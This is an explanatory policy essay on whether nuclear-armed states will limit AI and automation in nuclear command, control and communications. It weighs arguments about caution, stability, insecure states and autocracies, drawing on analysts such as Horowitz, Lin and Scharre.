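# Will Nuclear-Armed States Keep Dangerous AI Out of Nuclear Command?

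## What the claim says, and how nuclear weapons are commanded

Nuclear command and control, also called NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which built by far the largest arsenals, used computers in this work from early in the Cold War, and software now helps watch for missile launches, transmit orders and guide warheads. As far as anyone outside government can tell, people still judge whether an attack is real and decide how to respond.

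Recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of how much more of the work states will automate. Some analysts expect them to be careful, because an accidental nuclear war would be a catastrophe for the state that started it as well as for its victim. On this view, even governments that eagerly automate their conventional forces will automate their nuclear forces slowly, and will use AI in them only where it makes nuclear war less likely.

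### A weak claim and a strong one

That expectation contains two claims. The weak claim is that states will not let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The strong claim is that states will adopt autonomy in their nuclear forces only where it increases stability.

The weak claim has a good deal of support. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2019) saw what looked like general agreement among nuclear-armed states against automating command any further, although ordinary software was good enough to do so. Another chapter says it is hard to imagine leaders explicitly delegating the launch decision in the near future, but warns that the Soviet Union moved some way in that direction in the 1980s with a "dead hand", a system meant to ensure nuclear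 retaliation if the leadership was destroyed, with little or no further human decision.

The closest published statement of the strong claim is *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). It argues that states know how readily operators overtrust machines, and that this knowledge will probably keep most states from automating early warning or command any further. It allows two exceptions. A state might combine people and machines more closely to catch false alarms, and a state that fears for its ability to retaliate might automate because it believes doing so will deter an attacker. The paper also considers it possible, though less likely, that a risk-tolerant government would automate to gain control over escalation.

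The exception for fearful states is large. Such a government acts on what it believes about its own deterrent. That belief may be mistaken, and even a correct one may alarm its neighbours. The 2019 forecast is therefore much more guarded than the strong claim.

Evidence for the weak claim is little evidence for the strong one. Even if every nuclear-armed state made and kept the official pledges of human control that several have made, a state could still let software filter the warnings its leader sees or rank the leader's options. It could also put warheads on uncrewed craft or hunt an adversary's submarines with autonomous vessels. Any of these might make the strong claim false while leaving the weak one true. The strong claim could also hold while the weak one fails. Someone who thinks that guaranteed retaliation calms a crisis, as Soviet officers reportedly did, could expect a state to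 build an automatic launch system because it enhances stability.

### Stability, retaliation and the "always/never" dilemma

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war can still happen under this condition, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it.

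The condition depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by firing first. For a state to retaliate, some of its missiles must survive, and so must somebody who can order their use. States therefore worry about decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off their leaders before they can order retaliation. One response is launch on warning, firing after an attack is detected and before it lands. Another is pre-delegation, which gives commanders below the national leader authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both make retaliation more certain but also make a mistaken launch easier.

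This trade-off is an instance of the "always/never" dilemma, which the political scientist Scott Sagan discussed in his work on nuclear accidents. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the legitimate leader orders it, and must never fire otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues report that Sagan judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. A warning system with a low threshold for alarm will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. An extra lock on a missile that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose superiors are dead.

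Automation does not remove the dilemma. If software shortens the steps between an order and a launch, the leader gains minutes to think before giving the order, but there are fewer points at which anyone could catch an error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which failure a state fears more.

### One warning, from sensor to missile

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as sounding an alarm when a particular signal arrives. It works reliably in predictable settings but badly in new ones. Machine learning derives its behaviour from data, which lets it recognise patterns that nobody could write down as rules, but even its designers often cannot explain a particular output. When Horowitz and colleagues wrote about autonomous systems in 2019, they mostly meant rule-based automation, because they considered machine learning too immature for nuclear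 operations. Their forecast therefore needs some care when applied to today's AI.

*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, divides the American system into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and directing them. More than 200 programmes serve these functions. A single warning passes through a much shorter series of steps.

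The process begins with detection. A satellite registers what looks like a rocket plume, or a radar picks up an object in flight, and rule-based software turns the signal into an alert. Machine learning might spot a launch sooner or pick it out of noisier data. But the world has no large record of nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the system on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out, and they could not be sure how it would behave in a real attack. An adversary might also feed it false signals.

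Officers then assess whether the alert is real, how big the attack is, and where it is heading. The United States relies on dual phenomenology, which means comparing at least two independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Older software already merges data from several command centres, and one American radar system was built to estimate where incoming warheads would land. Machine learning could draw on far more information, such as satellite images, intercepted signals and troop movements. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that it could predict whether an adversary is about to attack. Nobody has data on what reliably precedes a nuclear first strike, and a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate.

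How a system presents its findings also matters. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. A display that reported a flash would have left the interpretation to the officer on duty, but this would have taken a few more seconds.

The next step is advising the leader, and most of this advice is prepared before a crisis. Planners draw up a menu of options so that the leader does not have to invent one under pressure, and computers have long helped them with the logistics. Machine learning could go further by forecasting the adversary's response, revising plans as events unfold or recommending an option. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier places to use AI. Some liked the prospect of giving leaders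 more time, while others feared that faster analysis would lead to faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The workshop report also notes that states can gain decision time in other ways, such as changing their doctrine, and that nobody has properly compared these with AI.

The decision itself may have to be made within minutes. A chapter in Boulanin's volume compares the whole arrangement to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the response after a decision, and both are heavily automated. The bar between them is human assessment and choice. The chapter describes a risk that automation will spread inward from both ends until the weights meet, so that a fault in the warning system could pass straight into the response. This can happen even if a leader still makes the decision, when the leader has only the machine's account of events to go on.

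The transmission of launch orders has been partly automated for decades. The American command network has sent coded launch messages since the 1960s. A person has to start the transmission, but the network can complete it even if the command centres are then destroyed. Both superpowers also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders from the sky if other links failed. In 2016 American auditors found that the American network still ran on floppy disks. Machine learning could help defend the network against jamming and cyberattack, and long-endurance drones could replace lost satellites.

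Delivery is the last step and in one sense the most autonomous, because a ballistic missile steers itself to its target after launch and nobody can call it back. Machine learning could make such weapons more accurate and harder to jam. Uncrewed aircraft and submarines would be a bigger change. Boulanin notes that sending a drone on patrol is less final than firing a missile, because its owner may still recall it. Recall is harder under water, where remote control is impractical and where Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon would travel.

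### People in, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" between a machine's sensing and its action. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself, though a person can intervene to stop it. Horowitz and colleagues use "full autonomy" for a system that runs for some period without supervision. The arrangement can change during a weapon's use. For example, a ballistic missile has a human in the loop until launch and nobody in it afterwards.

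Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person thinks before approving. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Experiments have found it among people working with very good but imperfect aids, and it has also killed people in war. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say over firing, but they trusted a radar system that was wrong and shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

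The opposite of automation bias is the trust gap, an unwillingness to rely on a machine that performs better than people believe. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though better rifles were available. In nuclear warning, automation bias could lead an officer to believe a false alarm, while a trust gap could lead the same officer to ignore a good system that would have exposed it. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap could still serve as a hedge in detecting missile attacks.

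### What each use could do to stability

The table lists the main uses of automation and AI that Horowitz and colleagues, Boulanin and the Federation of American Scientists discuss. For each use, it gives the most plausible way it could increase stability and the most plausible way it could reduce it, by affecting how long leaders have to decide, the survival of forces, the chance of an accident, or the ability to reverse a step once taken.

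| Use | How it could stabilise | How it could destabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Chance of accident: staff find faulty parts before they fail | Chance of accident: a small risk, mainly that staff lose skills |
| Communications | Survival of forces: orders get through despite jamming or damage | Chance of accident: a mistaken order spreads quickly, with fewer checks |
| Early warning | Time to decide: earlier detection leaves more minutes to check an alarm | Chance of accident: poor training data or spoofing produces a false alarm that officers believe |
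| Decision advice | Time to decide: fast sifting of data may reassure a leader that no attack is coming | Time to decide: fast advice creates pressure for a fast answer |
| Targeting | Chance of accident: rapid retargeting lets missiles point at open ocean in peacetime | Survival of forces: a rival fears that its mobile missiles and submarines are no longer hidden |
| Uncrewed delivery | Survival of forces and ability to reverse: long patrols are hard to find, and some craft can return | Chance of accident and ability to reverse: no crew notices an error, and a hacked or lost craft may not respond |
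| Automatic launch | Time to decide: leaders sure of retaliation have less reason to fire early | Ability to reverse: a false trigger could start a war that nobody can stop |

Every row has an entry on both sides, and the balance often depends on design and training. Speed is the clearest example. Faster processing gives a leader more time only if everyone else keeps the same pace. SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI may instead push decision-makers to react faster, with more room for miscalculation.

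A state that can target its rival's missile launchers by tracking them may feel safer, while the rival feels more exposed and more tempted to fire early. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would soon permit a disarming strike, since a mobile launcher can move before the weapon arrives and the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. But fear of the capability could undermine stability even if the capability falls short. Strategic stability concerns the pressure on both sides, so a system doesn't meet the strong claim's test just because the state using it sincerely believes it is protective.

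Some rows are also better evidence of caution than others. Using AI to predict when a part will wear out does not make a state less safe, and a reckless government would do it as readily as a prudent one. Restraint in early warning, targeting or uncrewed delivery would be better evidence, because the state gives up a possible military advantage. Even then, a state that has not yet automated a task may be cautious or may just lack the equipment. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* lists unreliable output among several technical and logistical obstacles that could slow adoption, and the Federation of American Scientists report describes much of the American system as too old to run modern AI at all.

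## The view that fear of nuclear accidents will keep AI out of dangerous roles

Some nuclear-armed states may have left tasks to people only because they lack the equipment to automate them. Anyone who expects these states to hold back once they have the equipment needs to explain why they would.

Horowitz gives reasons for this view in the part of his 2026 article on why AI may not undermine strategic stability. He ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office before writing it, and much of his argument rests on how military organisations behave. He also sets out the opposite case, and thinks there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about which side is right. The view is therefore an argument about incentives, and there are very few actual decisions about AI to test it against.

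### Why a state would hold back

Militaries want their systems to work, and modern armed forces test equipment before relying on it. A warning system with large safety flaws would do its job badly. Many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that a state has fully automated its early warning, and Horowitz asks why any military would do that. In the American military, the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to adopting it.

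One objection is that armed forces everywhere run computer networks with known security holes. Horowitz replies that these networks work well unless somebody hacks them, whereas a badly trained algorithm can fail without an attacker. That is a fair distinction, but a military can reject a faulty system only if its tests reveal the fault, and a missile-warning system may run for decades without encountering the event it is meant to detect.

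Machine learning makes this problem worse. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they have ground truth to compare it with. There is almost none for nuclear attacks. He adds that machine learning is fundamentally statistical, so a system can identify signals that tend to accompany an attack but cannot give a causal explanation for its conclusion. A leader deciding whether to believe the warning would want that explanation.

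These difficulties will restrain a government only if it knows about them. Horowitz thinks militaries increasingly do, but his account of how technologies mature gives some reason for doubt. Users often overrate a new technology at first, then underrate it, and only later judge it accurately. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is strong enough to get an algorithm deployed while serious reliability problems remain. The caution argument is weakest if progress is moderate, because very fast progress might fix the problems before they matter, and very slow progress would make it clear to militaries that the technology was unready.

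Horowitz, citing the political scientist Dan Reiter, also argues that leaders want to control how far a conflict escalates. A president who has given the launch decision to a machine can't decide at the last moment to wait or bargain. Horowitz expects most states to reject uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines if these would weaken their control, and an American general made a similar argument in 2016 for keeping a crew aboard the B-21 bomber. Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception. Giving up control can also be attractive, because automation might make a nuclear threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

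This argument rests on how serious a mistake could be. Horowitz compares too much faith in a calculator, which might spoil a restaurant bill, with too much faith in a missile detector, which could start a nuclear war. States have built complex procedures to make sure that any nuclear use is deliberate. Horowitz concedes that these procedures can fail and may even make accidents more likely, and claims only that militaries are paying attention. That claim is modest, because a state can try hard to avoid an accident and still choose the system that causes one. Fear of accidents can also be a reason to use machines, since tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes too.

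### Uses that could make war less likely

People who expect caution think states will still use some AI, but will prefer uses that lower the chance of a war started by mistake.

One benefit is faster recognition of a launch. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, and software that identifies a launch sooner gives the leader more of that time to decide. Horowitz connects this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate thought. People under time pressure rely more on the quick kind. With a few more minutes, a leader could deliberate and would be under less pressure to order a pre-emptive strike because of a false warning, though this depends on somebody using those minutes to check the warning.

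AI might also help identify false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes three ways. Software can judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. The contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such a filter for the US Space Force in 2024. Software can also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Finally, it can look for odd patterns in sensor readings, which may indicate broken equipment. This could be especially useful because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

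These tasks avoid part of the data problem. Engineers have records of real missile launches, so they can test whether software recognises a missile, but they have no comparable way to test whether it recognises an attack. Agahi similarly argues that deciding whether a detected launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI system may lack.

In November 1979, somebody caused an American false alarm by inadvertently loading a training tape into an operational warning computer. A realistic training tape supplies the sensor data that a real attack would produce, and Lin concludes that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Agahi's filters would probably not have helped, since the simulated missiles would have behaved like missiles and no sensor was broken. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data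 to catch the error.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, modelled on the American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. Two AI systems, built with different algorithms and trained on different data, would have to agree. An adversary who had learned to fool one might not fool the other. The protection would be weaker if both sets of training data came from simulations that shared wrong assumptions about how an attack begins.

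AI could also protect the command network against jamming and cyberattack, which would make retaliation more certain and so ease the pressure to fire early. Depp and Scharre count a more resilient second-strike capability among the main benefits of AI, along with better warning. Two years later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) named cybersecurity for nuclear command as an area where work was continuing, although nuclear uses of AI in general were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

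AI could also strengthen control over the people who handle the weapons. The United States continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear duties for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, alcohol problems or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sift this information and flag cases for human review. AI could also help confirm identities at entrances, for example by recognising how a person walks. Neither use would alarm a rival state very much.

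### Proposals for careful use

Most of the writers who describe these benefits are giving governments advice, and they differ on how much caution to expect without it.

Scharre co-wrote the guarded 2019 forecast, but in a 2024 article he and Depp warn American officials against assuming that other states will be responsible. As evidence that other governments see the risks differently, they cite two Russian systems, the Soviet-built "dead hand" Perimeter and the Poseidon underwater drone. They also fear "creeping automation", in which states add one system after another without deciding how much automation they want.

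They propose detailed rules, including that the United States explicitly rule out a dead hand and keep nuclear weapons off any uncrewed craft that is meant to return. They point out that the American military has lost drones before. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact, and in 2011 a secret stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands. They also ask how much raw data an officer should see alongside an algorithm's conclusion, and whether a person may simply pass a machine's recommendation to the president. There would be less need for such rules if fear of accidents were enough to settle these questions.

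Lin offers five principles for policymakers:

1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command, and they need enough independent information to exercise judgement.
2. The risk of an AI system depends on the forces around it. A false warning is more dangerous to a state with vulnerable missile silos, which may feel that it must launch before the silos are destroyed.
3. Agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
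4. A state can still reduce the risks from its own AI through self-restraint.
5. AI can increase human control in some settings, as with access to weapons.

For the fourth principle, Lin gives six signs that a use is less risky: mistakes have small consequences, businesses are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails. He doesn't combine these into a score, but the more of them a use shows, the better the case for it. Predictive maintenance does well by these criteria, while recommending a course of action in the middle of a war does badly.

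A proposal from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, tests these criteria. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) rejects any AI authority over launch or targets, but he wants the Pentagon to model Chinese leaders and their decisions and to use the forecasts as one input among others. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

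Peters concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. The conclusion depends on that condition, but there is no record of comparable crises to check the 10% against, and Lin names assessing intent as a task AI is poorly suited to. The proposal does better on other criteria, since a commander could ignore the forecast and planners could study it at leisure before a war. But Peters also wants it available in the most acute crises, when review would be hardest.

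His article also quotes General Anthony Cotton, who as head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to people. Horowitz hoped AI would give leaders more time to think, but a military can keep humans in charge and still use the same software to make them decide faster.

### From fearing accidents to preserving stability

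Even if nuclear-armed states test their systems, keep control of launch and fear an accident, it doesn't follow that they will adopt only AI that increases stability. These premises are about the state that owns the system, but stability also depends on its rival.

A state that fears accidents has no particular reason to refuse software for finding submarines. A navy can test it on real submarines, including its own, no leader loses control of a weapon by using it, and a false contact in peacetime does little harm. But, as with the tracking of mobile missiles, it could pressure a rival that relies on hidden submarines to fire first. Horowitz doubts that such software will soon make the oceans transparent, since underwater drones have little power and poor communications, and a navy would need a huge number of sensors. These are reasons to think the technology will disappoint, but not that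 a cautious state would decline to try it.

Lin imagines an AI outside the nuclear forces with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could take the attack as a strategic threat. The danger of nuclear war would then increase even if both governments had kept AI out of nuclear command.

States will probably be cautious about delegating launch to a machine, because that would be a conspicuous decision with an obvious worst case. They may be less cautious about software for intelligence and advice, which can arrive gradually, often through staff who aren't thinking about nuclear war. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), argues that AI is already entering this wider set of tasks. She also warns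 that safety reviewers may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test the technology. If she is right, states' desire for systems that work will keep out fewer bad ones than Horowitz's argument suggests.

A reported near miss in 2026 shows how an AI error can go unnoticed until a military operation is under way. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relaying a CNN report based on four anonymous sources, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after intelligence indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and the chatbot drew a false conclusion from classified and public information. The analyst missed the error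 and used AI again to format the report, which then looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

This mistake had nothing to do with launching a nuclear weapon, and people caught it, but late. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them. A government could sincerely intend to keep AI away from the launch decision while its analysts worked this way. In a nuclear crisis, a false report like this could shape what a leader believed about the enemy before any missile warning arrived.

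Even where states have been slow to adopt AI, fear of accidents may not be the reason. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recalls that nuclear policy staff generally felt they had too many other problems to take up AI, including how many weapons the country needed and delays to modernisation programmes. Restraint of this kind could end once staff have time to consider AI.

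### A shared interest in avoiding accidental war

A defender of the caution view can answer that a state has selfish reasons to care about its rival's fears, because both countries suffer if a frightened rival launches by mistake. A prudent government should therefore treat the alarm its own systems cause as a danger to itself, and rivals should be able to cooperate on reducing that alarm.

Nuclear-armed rivals have worked together before to reduce the risk of a war nobody intended. Horowitz points to confidence-building measures, such as notification and information sharing. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up procedures to stop naval encounters from escalating through misunderstanding. Horowitz suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems, partly because a state whose software has malfunctioned may struggle to convince others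 that it was an accident. But he thinks the 1972 agreement reduced risk only mildly.

The same interest brought American and Chinese officials together in 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes their plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements have no verification or enforcement, and the two governments remain fierce competitors in AI. Experts from both countries have proposed going further. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system, while Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack such systems autonomously. Neither government has endorsed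 the proposals.

The common interest covers some dangers much better than others. Each side would like the other's warning system to be free of false alarms, but may not want the other's submarines to stay hidden, because finding them could be an advantage in war. Restraint in hunting submarines means giving up that advantage in the hope that the rival does the same, and the rival's promise would be hard to check. Lin notes that satellites could detect silos and submarines under construction during the Cold War, but an inspector looking at a computer cannot easily tell what its code is for.

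Even cooperation on safety can carry a military risk, because information that makes a rival's AI more reliable may also make its forces more effective. Horowitz thinks the easiest agreements would resemble the sharing of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because these improve safety without adding military capability. He doesn't know how to do the equivalent for AI.

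### When caution goes too far

Fear of accidents could also stop governments from adopting AI that would prevent accidents. A government that adopts no AI technically fits the claim that states will adopt only stabilising AI, but it also goes without those safeguards.

Horowitz considers this the main danger of the trust-gap period, after the early enthusiasm has faded. He cites a survey from almost a decade ago in which soldiers on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Early accidents can deepen such distrust and turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology, including the parts that work. Depp and Scharre warn that without clear guidance, the American military may also pass up valuable uses of AI, or adopt harmful ones.

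Lin proposes starting with low-stakes tasks such as maintenance, where mistakes do little harm and staff can learn from them. This is sensible, but the experience only partly prepares them for handling warnings of attack. A maintenance crew can open up a missile to check whether the software was right about a worn part, whereas an officer who receives a warning has only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

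## The view that insecure nuclear states will accept more dangerous automation

Every nuclear-armed government has reason to fear an accidental launch, but some are less certain than others that they could retaliate after an attack. A government that is sure it could retaliate loses little by refusing to automate. One that expects an enemy to kill its leaders or destroy its missiles at the start of a war may decide that an unreliable automated system is better than no retaliation at all.

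Horowitz and colleagues based their 2019 forecast on the proposition that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from automation. Such a state might automate its early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, let weapons select some of their own targets, or automate more of its launch procedure. Horowitz restated the proposition in 2026 and applied it to machine learning as well as older automation. He also thinks it matters how heavily a state relies on its nuclear weapons compared with its conventional forces. He presents this as a tendency, all else being equal.

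### Predictions for five states

On this view, the United States should be among the states least tempted to automate. Horowitz and colleagues expected states like it to keep their existing, less automated systems, because extra speed would not be worth the risk of an accident. Horowitz suggests that confidence in the existing systems may be one reason senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system. But a former White House official recalled that nuclear policy staff had too many other problems to give AI much attention, so this lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence for the view.

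Russia is harder to place because it has about as many warheads as the United States, yet its leaders fear that American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons could together neutralise its deterrent. They also see their conventional forces as inferior. The proposition therefore predicts that Russia will be interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. The Poseidon underwater drone fits that prediction, as does a Russian air force general's statement in 2012 that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. But the argument becomes circular if an analyst infers Russia's insecurity from its interest in such weapons and then cites the weapons as confirmation.

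According to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Chinese officials worry that their warning systems would miss a sudden attack on their nuclear forces. American officials worry more about false alarms. A state that mainly fears missing an attack should want faster detection and tolerate more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues say this fear partly explains China's heavy investment in AI to support military decisions.

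China's history supports the proposition less. Press (2023) points out in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that China had a vulnerable arsenal for years and explained that it did not think assured retaliation was necessary. A government can evidently have a weak second-strike capability without feeling much pressure to fix it. China has since begun to build a force that could reliably retaliate. If the proposition is right, China's willingness to take risks with automation should fall as that force grows.

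Horowitz is more tentative about Pakistan, which he says "might" be relatively tempted. Pakistan faces a much larger conventional rival in India and has indicated that it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a war it was losing. But it could also spend its money on a bigger arsenal or better missiles, which Horowitz notes could reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI.

North Korea is the clearest case. In a 2020 briefing on his research with colleagues, Horowitz told academics who work with US Strategic Command that North Korea should, in theory, be more interested in autonomy of all kinds, especially in uncrewed nuclear vehicles. His reasons were that it is a fairly new nuclear power, has inferior conventional forces, fears a strike on its leadership and has a repressive government. He also expects insecure states to be less willing to sign an agreement that keeps people in control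 of launch, because they have more to gain from an automatic trigger.

### When automation looks worth the risk

A simple inequality shows how two governments that fear accidents equally could make opposite choices. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a government is considering a system that would make retaliation more likely after an attack on its leaders. It adopts the system if

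a × d × V > f × C

where:

- a is the yearly chance of a decapitating attack
- d is the cut in the chance that retaliation fails after such an attack
- V is the value the government places on retaliating
- f is the added yearly chance of a false launch
- C is the cost of a false launch.

Suppose a is 1%, f is 0.1%, and V equals C. In a secure state, the system might cut the chance that retaliation fails from 2% to 1%, so d is 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is then 0.01% of V a year. The expected loss is 0.1% of C, which is ten times as much, so the government refuses the system.

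In an insecure state, the same system might cut the chance of failure from 60% to 20%, so d is 40 points. The benefit rises to 0.4% of V, four times the expected loss (f × C), so the government accepts the system. A government accepts when d is greater than (f × C) / (a × V), which is 10 points with these numbers.

The threshold depends on the other terms. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 10%, the threshold would fall to 1 point, and even the secure state would be on the borderline. If the harm from a false launch were five times the value of retaliation, the threshold would be 50 points and both states would refuse. The proposition is therefore compatible with a strong fear of accidents, as long as fear of failing to retaliate can sometimes outweigh it.

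The inequality includes only the harm that the deciding government cares about, but a false launch would also kill people in the target country and perhaps elsewhere. If the harm to everyone else were four times the harm to the state itself, the total harm would be 5C and the threshold 50 points. The insecure state, at 40 points, would benefit from automating, but the world as a whole would be worse off. The state's rival would also be in more danger. If a false launch would hit the rival's leaders, the rival's chance of suffering a decapitating attack would rise from 1% to 1.1%, and its threshold for automating would drop from 10 points to about 9.

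More seriously, the inequality leaves out automation's effect on a, even though the ability to retaliate is valuable mostly because it discourages attack. If the rival knows about the automated system and believes it would work, a may fall, as advocates of automatic retaliation hope. If the rival fears a malfunction, or decides to strike before the system is ready, a may rise. Even a small change would matter a great deal. If suffering an attack is as bad for the state as a false launch, then an increase in a from 1% to 1.1% is as bad as the whole added risk of a false launch.

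Governments would also have to guess these numbers. Early enthusiasm for a new technology could lead them to underestimate f, and fear of an enemy could lead them to overestimate a. Either mistake would make automation look better than it is.

Insecurity also doesn't automatically produce a large d. A dead hand can help if the enemy kills the leaders but leaves the missiles intact, but it may have nothing left to fire if the enemy can find and destroy the missiles. A state with vulnerable missiles would gain more from weapons that are harder to find, or from faster warning that let it launch before the attack landed. The prediction that insecure states will automate is therefore too vague, because it matters whether they fear losing their leaders or their missiles.

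### Leaders who distrust their own officers

Horowitz gives another, domestic reason to expect risky automation in some states. Autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and many try to prevent coups by promoting officers for loyalty over skill or by maintaining several armed organisations that can check one another. Robotic forces could let a small group of loyalists control a large military from a central post, with less need to trust soldiers.

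In nuclear forces, autocrats worry that an officer who secretly opposes the regime will refuse an order to launch. If software replaces some of the people between the leader and the missile, fewer people can refuse. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Horowitz writes that democracies such as the United States, Britain and Israel, by contrast, have high-technology militaries but regularly describe their trained personnel as the key to their success.

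This is a better argument for automating the execution of a launch order than for automating the decision to launch. An autocrat who wants to control every launch has no obvious reason to let a machine start one, and Horowitz accepts that autocrats may at first be wary of AI because they dislike delegating power. Automation also doesn't remove the problem of disloyalty, since people still have to write, install and maintain the software.

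But a fear of coups could make a fear of decapitation more dangerous. A leader who trusts his commanders can prepare for his own death by giving them authority to retaliate, but one who thinks they might overthrow him will be reluctant to do that and may prefer a machine that acts only if he is dead. He would then also be removing people who might catch a mistake, because an officer independent enough to disobey an order is also independent enough to doubt a false alarm.

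### Conventional wars that move too fast

AI in a rival's conventional forces can also make a state lose confidence that it could retaliate. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected algorithms to push fighting to "machine speed". Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. A government whose enemy can fight that fast may fear that it will lose the war, or its means of commanding nuclear forces, before its leaders understand what is happening.

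Horowitz and colleagues think such a government might respond by adopting launch on warning or pre-delegation, automating more of its launch process, or planning to strike first. The rival could cause this change even if it kept AI entirely out of its own nuclear forces. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could create similar pressure. Horowitz thinks AI is distinctive because leaders short of time may also trust an algorithm too much and rely on it instead of their own judgment.

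Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that military commanders want tight control over escalation, but thinks the fear that a rival will gain an advantage might outweigh this concern. He quotes Work, who said that the United States would not let a machine decide to use lethal force, but would have to decide how to compete if a rival was more willing to delegate to machines.

Fast conventional war may not have such drastic effects. Horowitz points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for decisions under severe time pressure. An army can collapse quickly without the state losing the missiles that deter its enemy. This is less reassuring where the same command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one may disable the other.

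AI might also make weak states feel safer. Businesses drive much of its development, and Horowitz and colleagues think it could spread more easily than stealth aircraft or fighter engines. A country that could defend itself better with cheap autonomous weapons might rely less on nuclear ones. Its leaders would fear defeat less, but they would still have little time to think if evenly matched forces on both sides fought at machine speed.

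### The argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy

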